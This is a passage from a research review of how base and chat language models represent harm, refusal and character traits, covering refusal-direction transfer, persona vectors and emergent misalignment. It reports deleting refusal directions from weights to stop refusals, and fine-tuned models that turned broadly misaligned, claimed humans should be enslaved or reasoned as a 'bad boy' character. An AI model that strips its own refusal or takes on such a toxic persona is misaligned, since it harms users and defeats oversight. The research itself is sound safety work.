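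Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned most of them about as much as it turned the harm direction. The 40-degree turn of OLMo-3's moral subspace may likewise be part of a general shift in the model's activations rather than a change specific to how it represents morality.

The probes did much worse on prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Their AUROC on the base models fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The harm direction in a base model therefore seems to mix actual harm with the appearance of harm.

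*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much higher scores, averaging an AUROC of 0.982 across 12 smaller models. But the harmful and harmless prompts came mostly from different datasets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Nearly all the harmful prompts in one dataset ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation to stop a classifier from using it.

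In three of the four model families, the base model's harm direction lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the chat version. Gemma-3 was the exception, because post-training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the base direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. The chat model still represented harm, but a developer who reused the base model's probe would have missed most harmful prompts.

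### Recognising harm and declining to help

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples might detect either harm or the model's upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

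At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were close to those for harmful requests it refused, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last token of the chat template, just before the model's answer, activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for accepted harmless requests, so they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

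Steering along either a harm direction or a refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the effects apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

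The change to "Certainly" is more informative because models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely whatever the model judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this direction mostly promotes refusal words. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harm steering, it changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a stricter test that matched steering strength and included a random direction.

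Experiments that change models' weights also support the separation between detecting harm and refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected its representation of harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning on harmless data. Llorente-Saguer found that harm detection changed by at most 0.003 AUROC in chat models whose refusal direction others had deleted from the weights.

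Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, so their experiments cannot show when the harm representation forms. Together with the transfer results, though, the experiments suggest that much of it forms in pretraining and that post-training connects it to refusal.

### What refusal depends on

Post-training could make refusal depend on harm alone or on moral content more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with matched pairs of requests, such as help embezzling an employer's funds and help managing them honestly.

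The method copies activations from one request's run into the other's and measures two effects just before the model answers. One is movement along the refusal direction, and the other is movement along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The experiment then copies only the part of the activations that lies along the $k$ leading moral directions, taken from a wider version of the moral subspace with up to 16 dimensions. The result is a fraction of the full effect:

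$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

| Moral directions copied ($k$) | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgment kept growing as more moral directions were copied, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and does not use most of the moral content that judgment uses. Harm is the largest input identified so far, but much of what drives refusal remains unknown, since the harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect unexplained and about 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions.

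This causal test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests. The 95% interval for the gap between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The test also measures movement along internal directions, not how often the model refuses.

Deletion experiments, which measure behaviour, only partly support the separation between moral judgment and refusal. Deleting OLMo-3's refusal direction from the weights reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments went from 75% to 79%. In a different test, deleting the moral-judgment direction from the activations at one layer raised refusals from 62% to 74%, while deleting any of five random directions left the refusal rate unchanged. Judgment and refusal may therefore not be entirely separate, even in OLMo-3.

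The results for Llama-3.1-8B were different. At layer 12, copying the moral directions produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 on judgment, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 at the same layer in OLMo-3. Copying the harm direction alone produced 0.59 of the full effect on refusal in Llama. Deleting Llama's refusal direction cut refusals only from 90% to 47.5%. It also lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, whereas random deletions left accuracy at about 75%. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to use much of the same moral content as judgment.

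Qwen2.5-7B fell between OLMo-3 and Llama, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B points to harm but is only correlational. These models differ in developer, size and type of post-training, so comparing them can't show why refusal draws on more moral content in some than in others.

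## Is refusal learned before post-training?

Base models refuse harmful requests even before post-training, according to tests by one team. Those tests came within months of a 2024 claim that base models do not refuse, made by the researchers who traced refusal in chat models to a single direction. Refusal looks more like a product of post-training than the concepts of truth and harm do, because few people on the web answer a request by explaining that it would be unsafe to help, while developers put many such replies into their fine-tuning data.

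### How often base models refuse

The second team gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model derived from each. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. In a later test by Du and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests and the Instruct version refused 98%. The base model refused only 1% of harmless requests, so something about the harmful requests prompted its refusals.

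These rates are rough, because both teams counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a list. Du and colleagues' list contains "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also "I don't", so a reply that begins "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal. A list can also miss refusals, because base models do not reliably use the stock phrases of a fine-tuned assistant, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) point out in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

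The wording of the refusals differed between models. Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read much like those of a chat model. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 often said that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which the team called an "incompetent refusal". These refusals express no objection to the request. They may still be a response to harm, since people also claim ignorance to avoid helping, but we can't tell from the wording alone.

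Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with a two-sentence description of a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, even though the description doesn't mention refusing. Many of Pythia's refusals were incompetent, and without the description it often produced nonsense. A base model predicts what the speaker in the text would say, and a polite assistant is more likely than a gangster's accomplice to refuse to help with a crime. The 48% figure therefore depends partly on the prompts used.

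Base models also often comply with harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested three base models on 420 harmful requests, some disguised to get past a model's defences, and on 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples, including 4,000 about safety. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers, base | Harmful answers, after SFT | Harmless prompts refused, base | Harmless prompts refused, after SFT |
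|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 | 31.0 | 0.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 62.4 |

The base models' harmless answers were not all refusals, because irrelevant or garbled replies also count as harmless. Qwen3-8B already behaved somewhat like an assistant before fine-tuning. Of the three base models, it gave the fewest harmful answers and refused the most harmless prompts. SFT made all three models safer, but it also made them refuse far more requests that they should have answered. Some refusal therefore exists before post-training, and post-training makes it much more common.

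### Evidence that chat models inherit the refusal direction

Like a truth direction, a refusal direction is a difference between two mean activations. It is a chat model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also looks for this direction in base models. It takes the direction from four chat models, runs the matching base models on harmful and harmless instructions, and measures the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's direction. In all four base models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The paper concludes that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes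 it for refusal.

The team that had measured refusal rates then added refusal directions to its three base models. This raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 48% to more than 88%, but also made the models refuse harmless requests. Directions from the chat models worked in the base models, which is successful backward transfer. This was true even in LLaMA 1, although the direction from that base model's own activations often produced the incompetent kind of refusal. The team concluded that chat fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. It was less sure about LLaMA 1, where the base and chat directions were less interchangeable.

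### Evidence that post-training builds a new one

Du and colleagues extended this work by testing forward transfer. They built each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, added it to the post-trained models, and counted how many of 100 other harmless requests the models refused. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model steered | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
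|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 2 | 75 | 9 |

The Llama base model's refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59% in the base model, so a bad direction doesn't fully explain why it had almost no effect on the Instruct model. By contrast, the base model's truth direction worked on the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own.

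The 85% for the SFT model is odd, because the base direction worked better there than in the base model it came from. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be so prone to refusing that a small push is enough to make it refuse, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Instruct. Pushing the SFT model along random directions of the same length would be an easy test of the first suggestion. The second is harder to support with these two models because their developers trained them separately, so they differ in much more than DPO.

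In the same experiment, Du and colleagues added the SFT model's refusal direction to the Instruct model, which then refused 98% of harmless requests. So two separate post-training runs on the same base model had produced something in common that the base model's direction largely lacked.

The base directions also had little effect on the Llama and Gemma chat models when researchers used them to weaken refusal, in a test where a direction's length does not matter. The length of the base direction therefore may not fully explain why adding it had little effect. It could still have contributed, because Du and colleagues added the raw difference between the two averages, which is smaller when a base model's harmful and harmless activations lie closer together.

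As noted earlier, the refusal directions of OLMo-3's base and Instruct models have a cosine of only 0.155, against a chance level of 0.070. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement at 13 checkpoints from the last stage of base-model training. Over these checkpoints, the base model's direction went from a cosine of 0.93 with its own final version to 1.0, but its cosine with the Instruct model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The cosine with the Instruct model's direction should also have risen if the base model had been gradually developing the assistant's refusal direction.

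Nguyen and colleagues post-trained each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways: by ordinary SFT, by SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training settings matched and the data were similar, though ORPO needed different prompts. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from the reasoning method.

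This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only amplifies a direction the base model already has, because three ways of amplifying the same direction should give similar results. Noise is also unlikely to explain the differences, since directions computed from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9 with one another. However, Tsatsos's work on harm found that fine-tuning also rotates directions unrelated to safety, so Nguyen and colleagues' result would be stronger with a comparison of how far unrelated directions moved in the same models.

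### How both findings can be right

The two groups of experiments measured different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between their results. The first group seems to show that the refusal direction is already in the base model, and the second that it mostly isn't.

The finding that the chat model's direction is active in base models means that harmful requests score higher along it than harmless ones. This can happen even if the direction has little to do with how the base model mainly separates the two.

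Suppose that a base model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests lie 10 units apart, and that the line between them has a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Measured along the chat direction, the gap is then

$$10 \times 0.155 = 1.55$$

Whether 1.55 units is a large difference depends on how much the activations vary along that direction. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are about three standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 94% of requests correctly. In that case, the chat direction would look clearly active in the base model, even though its cosine with the base model's own direction is only 0.155.

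Activations could plausibly vary little along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction of OLMo-3 Instruct is among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. Variation along the base model's own refusal direction is not unusually small. These measurements come from OLMo-3 and the activity results come from other models, so the example shows only that the two kinds of finding are compatible.

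Such activity requires only that the base model recognise harm, which it does to a fair degree, as the probes in the previous section showed. The name "refusal direction" obscures this because it comes from what the direction does in the chat model.

The same point helps to explain the low cosines. A chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. The difference between its two averages therefore contains both its recognition of harm, which we can call $h$, and its decision to refuse, $r$. A base model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests has a difference made up mostly of $h$. If $h$ and $r$ are perpendicular, and post-training leaves $h$ alone, the cosine between the two directions is

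$$\cos\theta = \frac{|h|}{\sqrt{|h|^2 + |r|^2}}$$

If $r$ is 6.4 times as long as $h$, this gives 0.15, close to the value in OLMo-3. Nobody has measured this ratio, but a large one is plausible at the token where Reblitz-Richardson read the directions, just before the answer starts, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse.

This account doesn't explain why steering the Instruct model along the base model's direction hardly made it refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that steering chat models along a harm direction made them refuse such requests, so the base model's direction should have had the same effect if it mostly represents harm. Perhaps it is a poor estimate of harm, because Du and colleagues chose the token that gave the most effective refusal direction, which may not be the token where the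 model represents harm best. Or post-training may have changed which harm signals lead to refusal.

### Forward and backward transfer test different things

Backward transfer tests whether the later layers of a base model can turn the chat model's refusal direction into a refusal. If the direction mostly promotes refusal words, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, steering a base model along it makes "I cannot" a likely opening, and any competent text predictor can finish the sentence. A successful test would then show that the base model can produce refusals, but not that it uses this direction to determine when to refuse.

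Forward transfer fails if post-training has tied refusal to a different signal, even if everything in the base model survives. We would therefore expect backward transfer to succeed and forward transfer to fail if pretraining teaches the model to recognize harm and write refusals, but much of the connection between the two forms during post-training. Some of that connection must exist earlier, because Llama-3.1-8B refuses 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones before any post-training.

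### Reading a direction at unfamiliar tokens

Researchers usually compute a chat model's refusal direction from its activations at the last special marker in its chat template, just before the answer starts. A base model may never have seen these markers in training, so its activations there could partly reflect how unfamiliar the input is. This would lower the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the chat model's for reasons unrelated to refusal.

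The Llama comparison is especially vulnerable to this problem. Du and colleagues gave the base model a plain-text layout and the post-trained models their official templates, and they read the direction at a different token in each of the three models. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between the Llama directions.

The other two model families provide a better test. For both Qwen and Gemma, Du and colleagues read the base and chat directions at the same position, the last token of the prompt. The Qwen base model also used its chat model's template, which it handles without trouble. Forward transfer was still weak, at 27% against 68% in Qwen and 9% against 75% in Gemma, so unfamiliar tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may be part of it, since transfer was stronger in Qwen, but a comparison of two models of very different sizes is weak evidence for this.

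A cleaner comparison would read both directions at the last word of the user's request, which has the same meaning for both models. But a chat model's decision to refuse shows most clearly at the markers. An experiment at the last word would mostly compare how the two models represent harm, and those representations are already fairly similar.

### Can two different directions do the same job?

Early trait directions could steer OLMo-3's finished assistant despite a low cosine, and something similar may hold for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions in chat models for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including declining to help with crime, declining to give professional advice, and saying a request is too vague or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosines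 of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Even so, the directions had nearly the same effect when added to a model. Adding any of them more strongly made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. They differed mainly in how the model refused, with some producing appeals to policy and others producing requests for missing information.

The cosine of 0.155 in OLMo-3 does not by itself show that the base and Instruct directions have different effects. Du and colleagues' steering results are better evidence of such a difference, because the base direction hardly works in the Llama and Gemma chat models. Running the same steering test on OLMo-3 at each stage of its post-training would show whether its low cosine reflects a difference in effect.

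Joad and colleagues' results may also help explain LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals. The directions they found fell into two broad groups, one for refusals on safety or policy grounds and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. People often say in ordinary web text that they don't know how to do something, so a base model could have learned the second kind of refusal well and the first kind badly. That would produce refusals like LLaMA 1's. Nobody seems to have tested this by computing the two kinds of direction in a base model.

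Base models refuse some harmful requests and respond to the chat model's refusal direction, so post-training cannot be creating refusal from nothing. Forward transfer fails in three chat models from three different developers, so post-training does not preserve the refusal direction the way it preserves the truth direction. As we saw earlier, noisy estimates cannot explain the low cosine similarity in OLMo-3. These results do not establish how much of the later mechanism is new and how much reconnects parts the base model already had.

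### Chatbot text in the training data

All of this assumes that a base model has learned from ordinary human text, which is no longer safe to assume. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have been posting its answers online ever since, including its refusals. A base model trained on many chatbot transcripts could refuse harmful requests simply by imitating a chatbot, in which case its refusals would come from another model's post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that, for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral, training on the outputs of other language models cannot be ruled out.

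*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) measured how common such text is by searching four training corpora for phrases that chatbots use about themselves. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus from before ChatGPT. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later web-based corpus, and 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data for OLMo 2.

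Chatbot language was therefore very rare in this web corpus. Šekrst had predicted that training on such text would make the OLMo 2 base model repeat a chatbot's stock sentences about itself, but it had little effect. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens did make the model produce them. This is some evidence that a small amount of chatbot text in the pretraining data is not enough to create an assistant's habits. But the model had only one billion parameters, the sentences concern self-description rather than refusal, and more recent web crawls probably contain more chatbot text.

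Developers also deliberately add assistant-like text to pretraining data. Qwen2's developers say they mixed instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. They have said less about Qwen 1.5, the version used in the refusal experiments, but it may have been pretrained on similar data.

OLMo-3 is the best-documented case. Ettinger and colleagues report that its midtraining mix contains 1.1 billion tokens from the Tulu 3 SFT data and 5 billion from Flan, an older collection of instructions. The mix also contains reasoning generated by finished models such as Gemini. They say the instruction data is meant to prepare the model for post-training.

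The Tulu data make up one per cent of OLMo-3's midtraining mix, but they may contain more copies of the phrase "as an AI language model" than all of its pretraining data. At the rate Šekrst found in a variant of the Tulu set, their 1.1 billion tokens would contain about 2,900 copies. At Dolma's rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data would contain about 1,700. These are rough estimates, because OLMo-3 uses newer versions of both datasets, but they show how a base model can be trained on a lot of chatbot text late in training even when its pretraining corpus contains almost none.

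The Llama SFT model that Du and colleagues tested was fine-tuned on the Tulu data and refused 99% of harmful requests. The OLMo-3 base model has therefore already been trained on data that can make a base model refuse almost all harmful requests, yet its refusal direction has little in common with that of the finished assistant.

One possible reason is the format of the midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues left out the template markers and separated the messages with blank lines. The model could learn what a refusal looks like, but not how to prepare one at markers it had never seen, which is where Reblitz-Richardson measured the direction. The weak relationship between the two directions may itself come from midtraining. We can't test this with the 13 checkpoints, because they all come from the stage after midtraining.

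Filtering could have a similar effect without adding any assistant text. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unwanted or unsafe utterances. If a filter removes pages where someone asks for something dangerous and gets it, a larger share of the dangerous requests that remain will be followed by a warning or a refusal. This is a plausible explanation for why the Gemma base model refuses fluently, but no experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the model.

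Some developers write refusals into the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web texts rewritten as conversations in which one speaker declines the other's request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the rate of successful attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% with a variant of the method. These rates were measured before any fine-tuning, though they track harmful output rather than refusal. How safely a base model behaves therefore depends partly on what its developers put in the corpus.

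### Base models from before ChatGPT

Base models can refuse requests without transcripts from ChatGPT in their training data, as older models show. All of LLaMA 1's web text predates November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data end in September 2022, also refuses some. Pythia was trained on the Pile, where Šekrst did not find the most familiar chatbot phrase. It refused 13% of requests with a bare prompt and all of them when the prompt described a polite assistant.

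These controls provide weaker evidence about mechanism. LLaMA 1 differs from the newer models as we would expect if chatbot text had shaped their refusals. Its refusals are blunter, it more often says it can't do the task, and its refusal direction matches its chat model's less closely. This suggests that models learn from human writing alone that people sometimes decline, and learn the familiar style of refusal from assistant text, whether developers add that text before or after post-training officially begins. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia are also less capable than Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction. When these models said they couldn't do a task, they may sometimes have been right.

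Researchers could use OLMo-3 to separate the effect of assistant text from that of capability, because its developers published checkpoints from before and after midtraining. They could give the same requests to the model just before and just after it is trained on the Tulu data, count refusals by reading the responses rather than matching phrases, and test forward transfer from each checkpoint. A jump in refusals during midtraining would mean that much of the apparent refusal in base models comes from post-training data included in midtraining.

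## Are character traits such as malice and sycophancy already represented, and does later fine-tuning draw on them?

Web text contained few chatbot refusals before 2022, but books and forums contain many speakers who are spiteful, fawning, rude or funny. Tracking these traits helps a network predict what a speaker will say next, so pretraining should produce representations of them, as it does for truth and harm.

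### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one character trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding these vectors in chat models. To find the vector for evil, for example, they record the model's activations while it answers a set of questions, first with instructions to behave in an evil way and then with instructions to behave in the opposite way. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

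Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced instructions with descriptions of a man called Alex. In one description, Alex carefully plans other people's suffering, and in the opposite one he is devoted to their wellbeing. They follow the description with the start of a hypothetical situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model continues the text.

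For each trait, the researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions. A second language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on both the trait and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector is again the difference between the average over continuations that show the trait and the average over those that show its opposite. The averages cover only the words the model wrote, so the vector does not simply encode the wording of the descriptions.

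To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model continued 20 new situations, this time with no description of Alex. If the vector represents malice, Alex should become malicious anyway.

### When the vectors appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 checkpoints of the OLMo-3-7B base model and to four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They could extract working vectors after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens, about 0.22% of the training run. The effect of the evil vector had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens. The humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining, perhaps because humour takes more skill with language than cruelty does.

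The vectors had formed by these dates at the latest. They may have formed earlier, since the model's text before then was too garbled to pass the coherence check.

One checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, shows how crude the early versions are. When the text began with Alex having to deal with business competitors, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote instead that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. That continuation scored 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. When asked how a refrigerator keeps things cold, the same checkpoint with the humour vector produced a muddled exchange about whether a freezer is just an icebox. This scored 39.6 for humour, which may be too high.

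The researchers also ran two controls at the same strength. One used random directions, and the other used the same continuations as the real vector but shuffled the labels marking which ones showed the trait. At five checkpoints, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of either control. The shuffled control is more convincing because it differs from the real vector only in the labels.

The average effect is modest, though. In the finished base model, the evil vector raised the average evil score on new situations from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. The scores varied widely, which suggests that a minority of continuations became very malicious while most barely changed.

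There also seems to be more than one direction for evil. The researchers extracted two more vectors, one from short dialogues and one from stories. Any two of the three vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector made the model more malicious in all three kinds of text, though one of the nine effects was not statistically significant. Joad and colleagues also found that quite different refusal directions had similar effects.

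The researchers also sorted the malicious continuations by motive. Cruelty as a means to an end was the most common, but cruelty for pleasure became more common as pretraining went on.

### What post-training does to the vectors

As described earlier, even the earliest usable vectors steer OLMo-3's finished assistant. This is surprising because the vectors come from third-person text about Alex, while the assistant answers a user in its own voice. The direction that makes a base model write about a malicious person also makes the assistant more malicious. This supports the persona selection model, in which the assistant is one of many characters a base model can write.

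After SFT, the impolite vector had less effect on the assistant than in the base model, and the other three had more. DPO then reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further, but post-training did not erase these directions.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to DPO introducing a preference against harmful content. That can only be part of the explanation, because many of OLMo-3's DPO pairs contrast an answer from a large model with one from a small model. Learning to prefer competent answers may also make a model harder to make malicious, but nobody has tested this.

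The researchers repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They couldn't tell when the vectors first appeared, because the vectors already existed in the model's earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through training. Vectors from the base model again steered the finished assistant, and post-training suppressed most of them less than in OLMo-3.

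In Apertus, early vectors for rudeness and sycophancy still worked on the finished assistant, but evil vectors from before about 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. Later evil vectors did work, so the assistant still inherited something from its base model. However, the finding that a direction from the first days of pretraining can make the finished assistant malicious comes only from OLMo-3.

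### Representing malice is different from being malicious

These experiments show that a base model has a usable representation of malice, but not that the model tends towards malice. Without steering, OLMo-3's continuations about Alex averaged 1.5 out of 100 for evil.

A model needs to represent traits like malice to do harmless tasks well, such as continuing *Othello* with Iago in character or noticing that the sender of an email is trying to cheat the reader. The safety concern is that later training might activate these representations when the model is speaking as the assistant. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether this happens.

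### Why emergent misalignment is a useful test

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) analyses an effect the team had discovered a year earlier. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. In the original experiments, the models behaved badly in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

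The training data contain nothing about enslaving people, so the broad behaviour must come from somewhere else. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) sets out two possible explanations. One is that the model treats the insecure code as evidence about its author. If someone who sabotages code is also likely to give cruel advice, training a model to write like that person will change its answers on every subject. The other is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

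A control by Betley's team favours the explanation based on the code's author. When the requests were for insecure code to use in a computer security class, fine-tuning on the same code mostly did not produce the effect. Writing insecure code for a class isn't malicious, so the code is no longer evidence of a malicious author.

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in base models, so the link between narrow and broad bad behaviour doesn't depend on a developer's particular post-training methods.

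### A feature for toxic characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that fine-tuning draws on structure inherited from pretraining, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining documents. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They therefore identified the features in the base model but tested their effects in the post-trained one.

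The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. On web text, it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had shot up. In chat data, it is active when users ask the model to play a character without ethics. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

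Adding the toxic persona feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the feature from misaligned models made them less misaligned. In the study's main comparison, the feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. The activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers did not become measurably misaligned until the share was at least 25%.

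Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of them nasty. A nasty character makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening it is an easy way for fine-tuning on bad advice to reduce the prediction error. This also makes the character's other behaviour more probable.

The paper's reinforcement learning experiments support this. When a reasoning model was rewarded for bad answers but shown no examples of them, it also became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so it is hard to see how scores alone could specify a malicious character unless the model already represented one. Some models trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

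Misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of a misaligned model's answers were still misaligned. We would expect this if fine-tuning had changed the strength of an existing character, although a shallow new habit might disappear just as quickly.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the method can only find inherited features. An autoencoder trained on a base model breaks activations into features that the base model represents, so it would miss a mechanism that fine-tuning created. The steering results show that the toxic persona feature matters, but they can't rule out that a new mechanism matters too.

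### A subspace found before the harmful fine-tuning

Nadaf instead looked for the structure before training any misaligned model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write an answer and then read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in its activations comes from the description of the speaker.

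Nadaf did this for four domains, including code and sports advice, and summarised the differences in each as a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. So the model represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way. Most of this shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

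Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on this structure by deleting it from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

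The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task with the subspace deleted. Its tendency to give the bad advice it was being trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Deletion may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, in which case it would have had nothing to generalise. The random subspace was also a lenient control, since Nadaf did not match it to the deleted subspace for how much of the model's activity it carried. The experiment that added the structure is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

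Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs also did not reproduce the effect of the security-class framing. Models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on plain insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The framing did have an effect in the first training step, which made misaligned answers more probable in both cases, but about 7% more strongly for the plain version.

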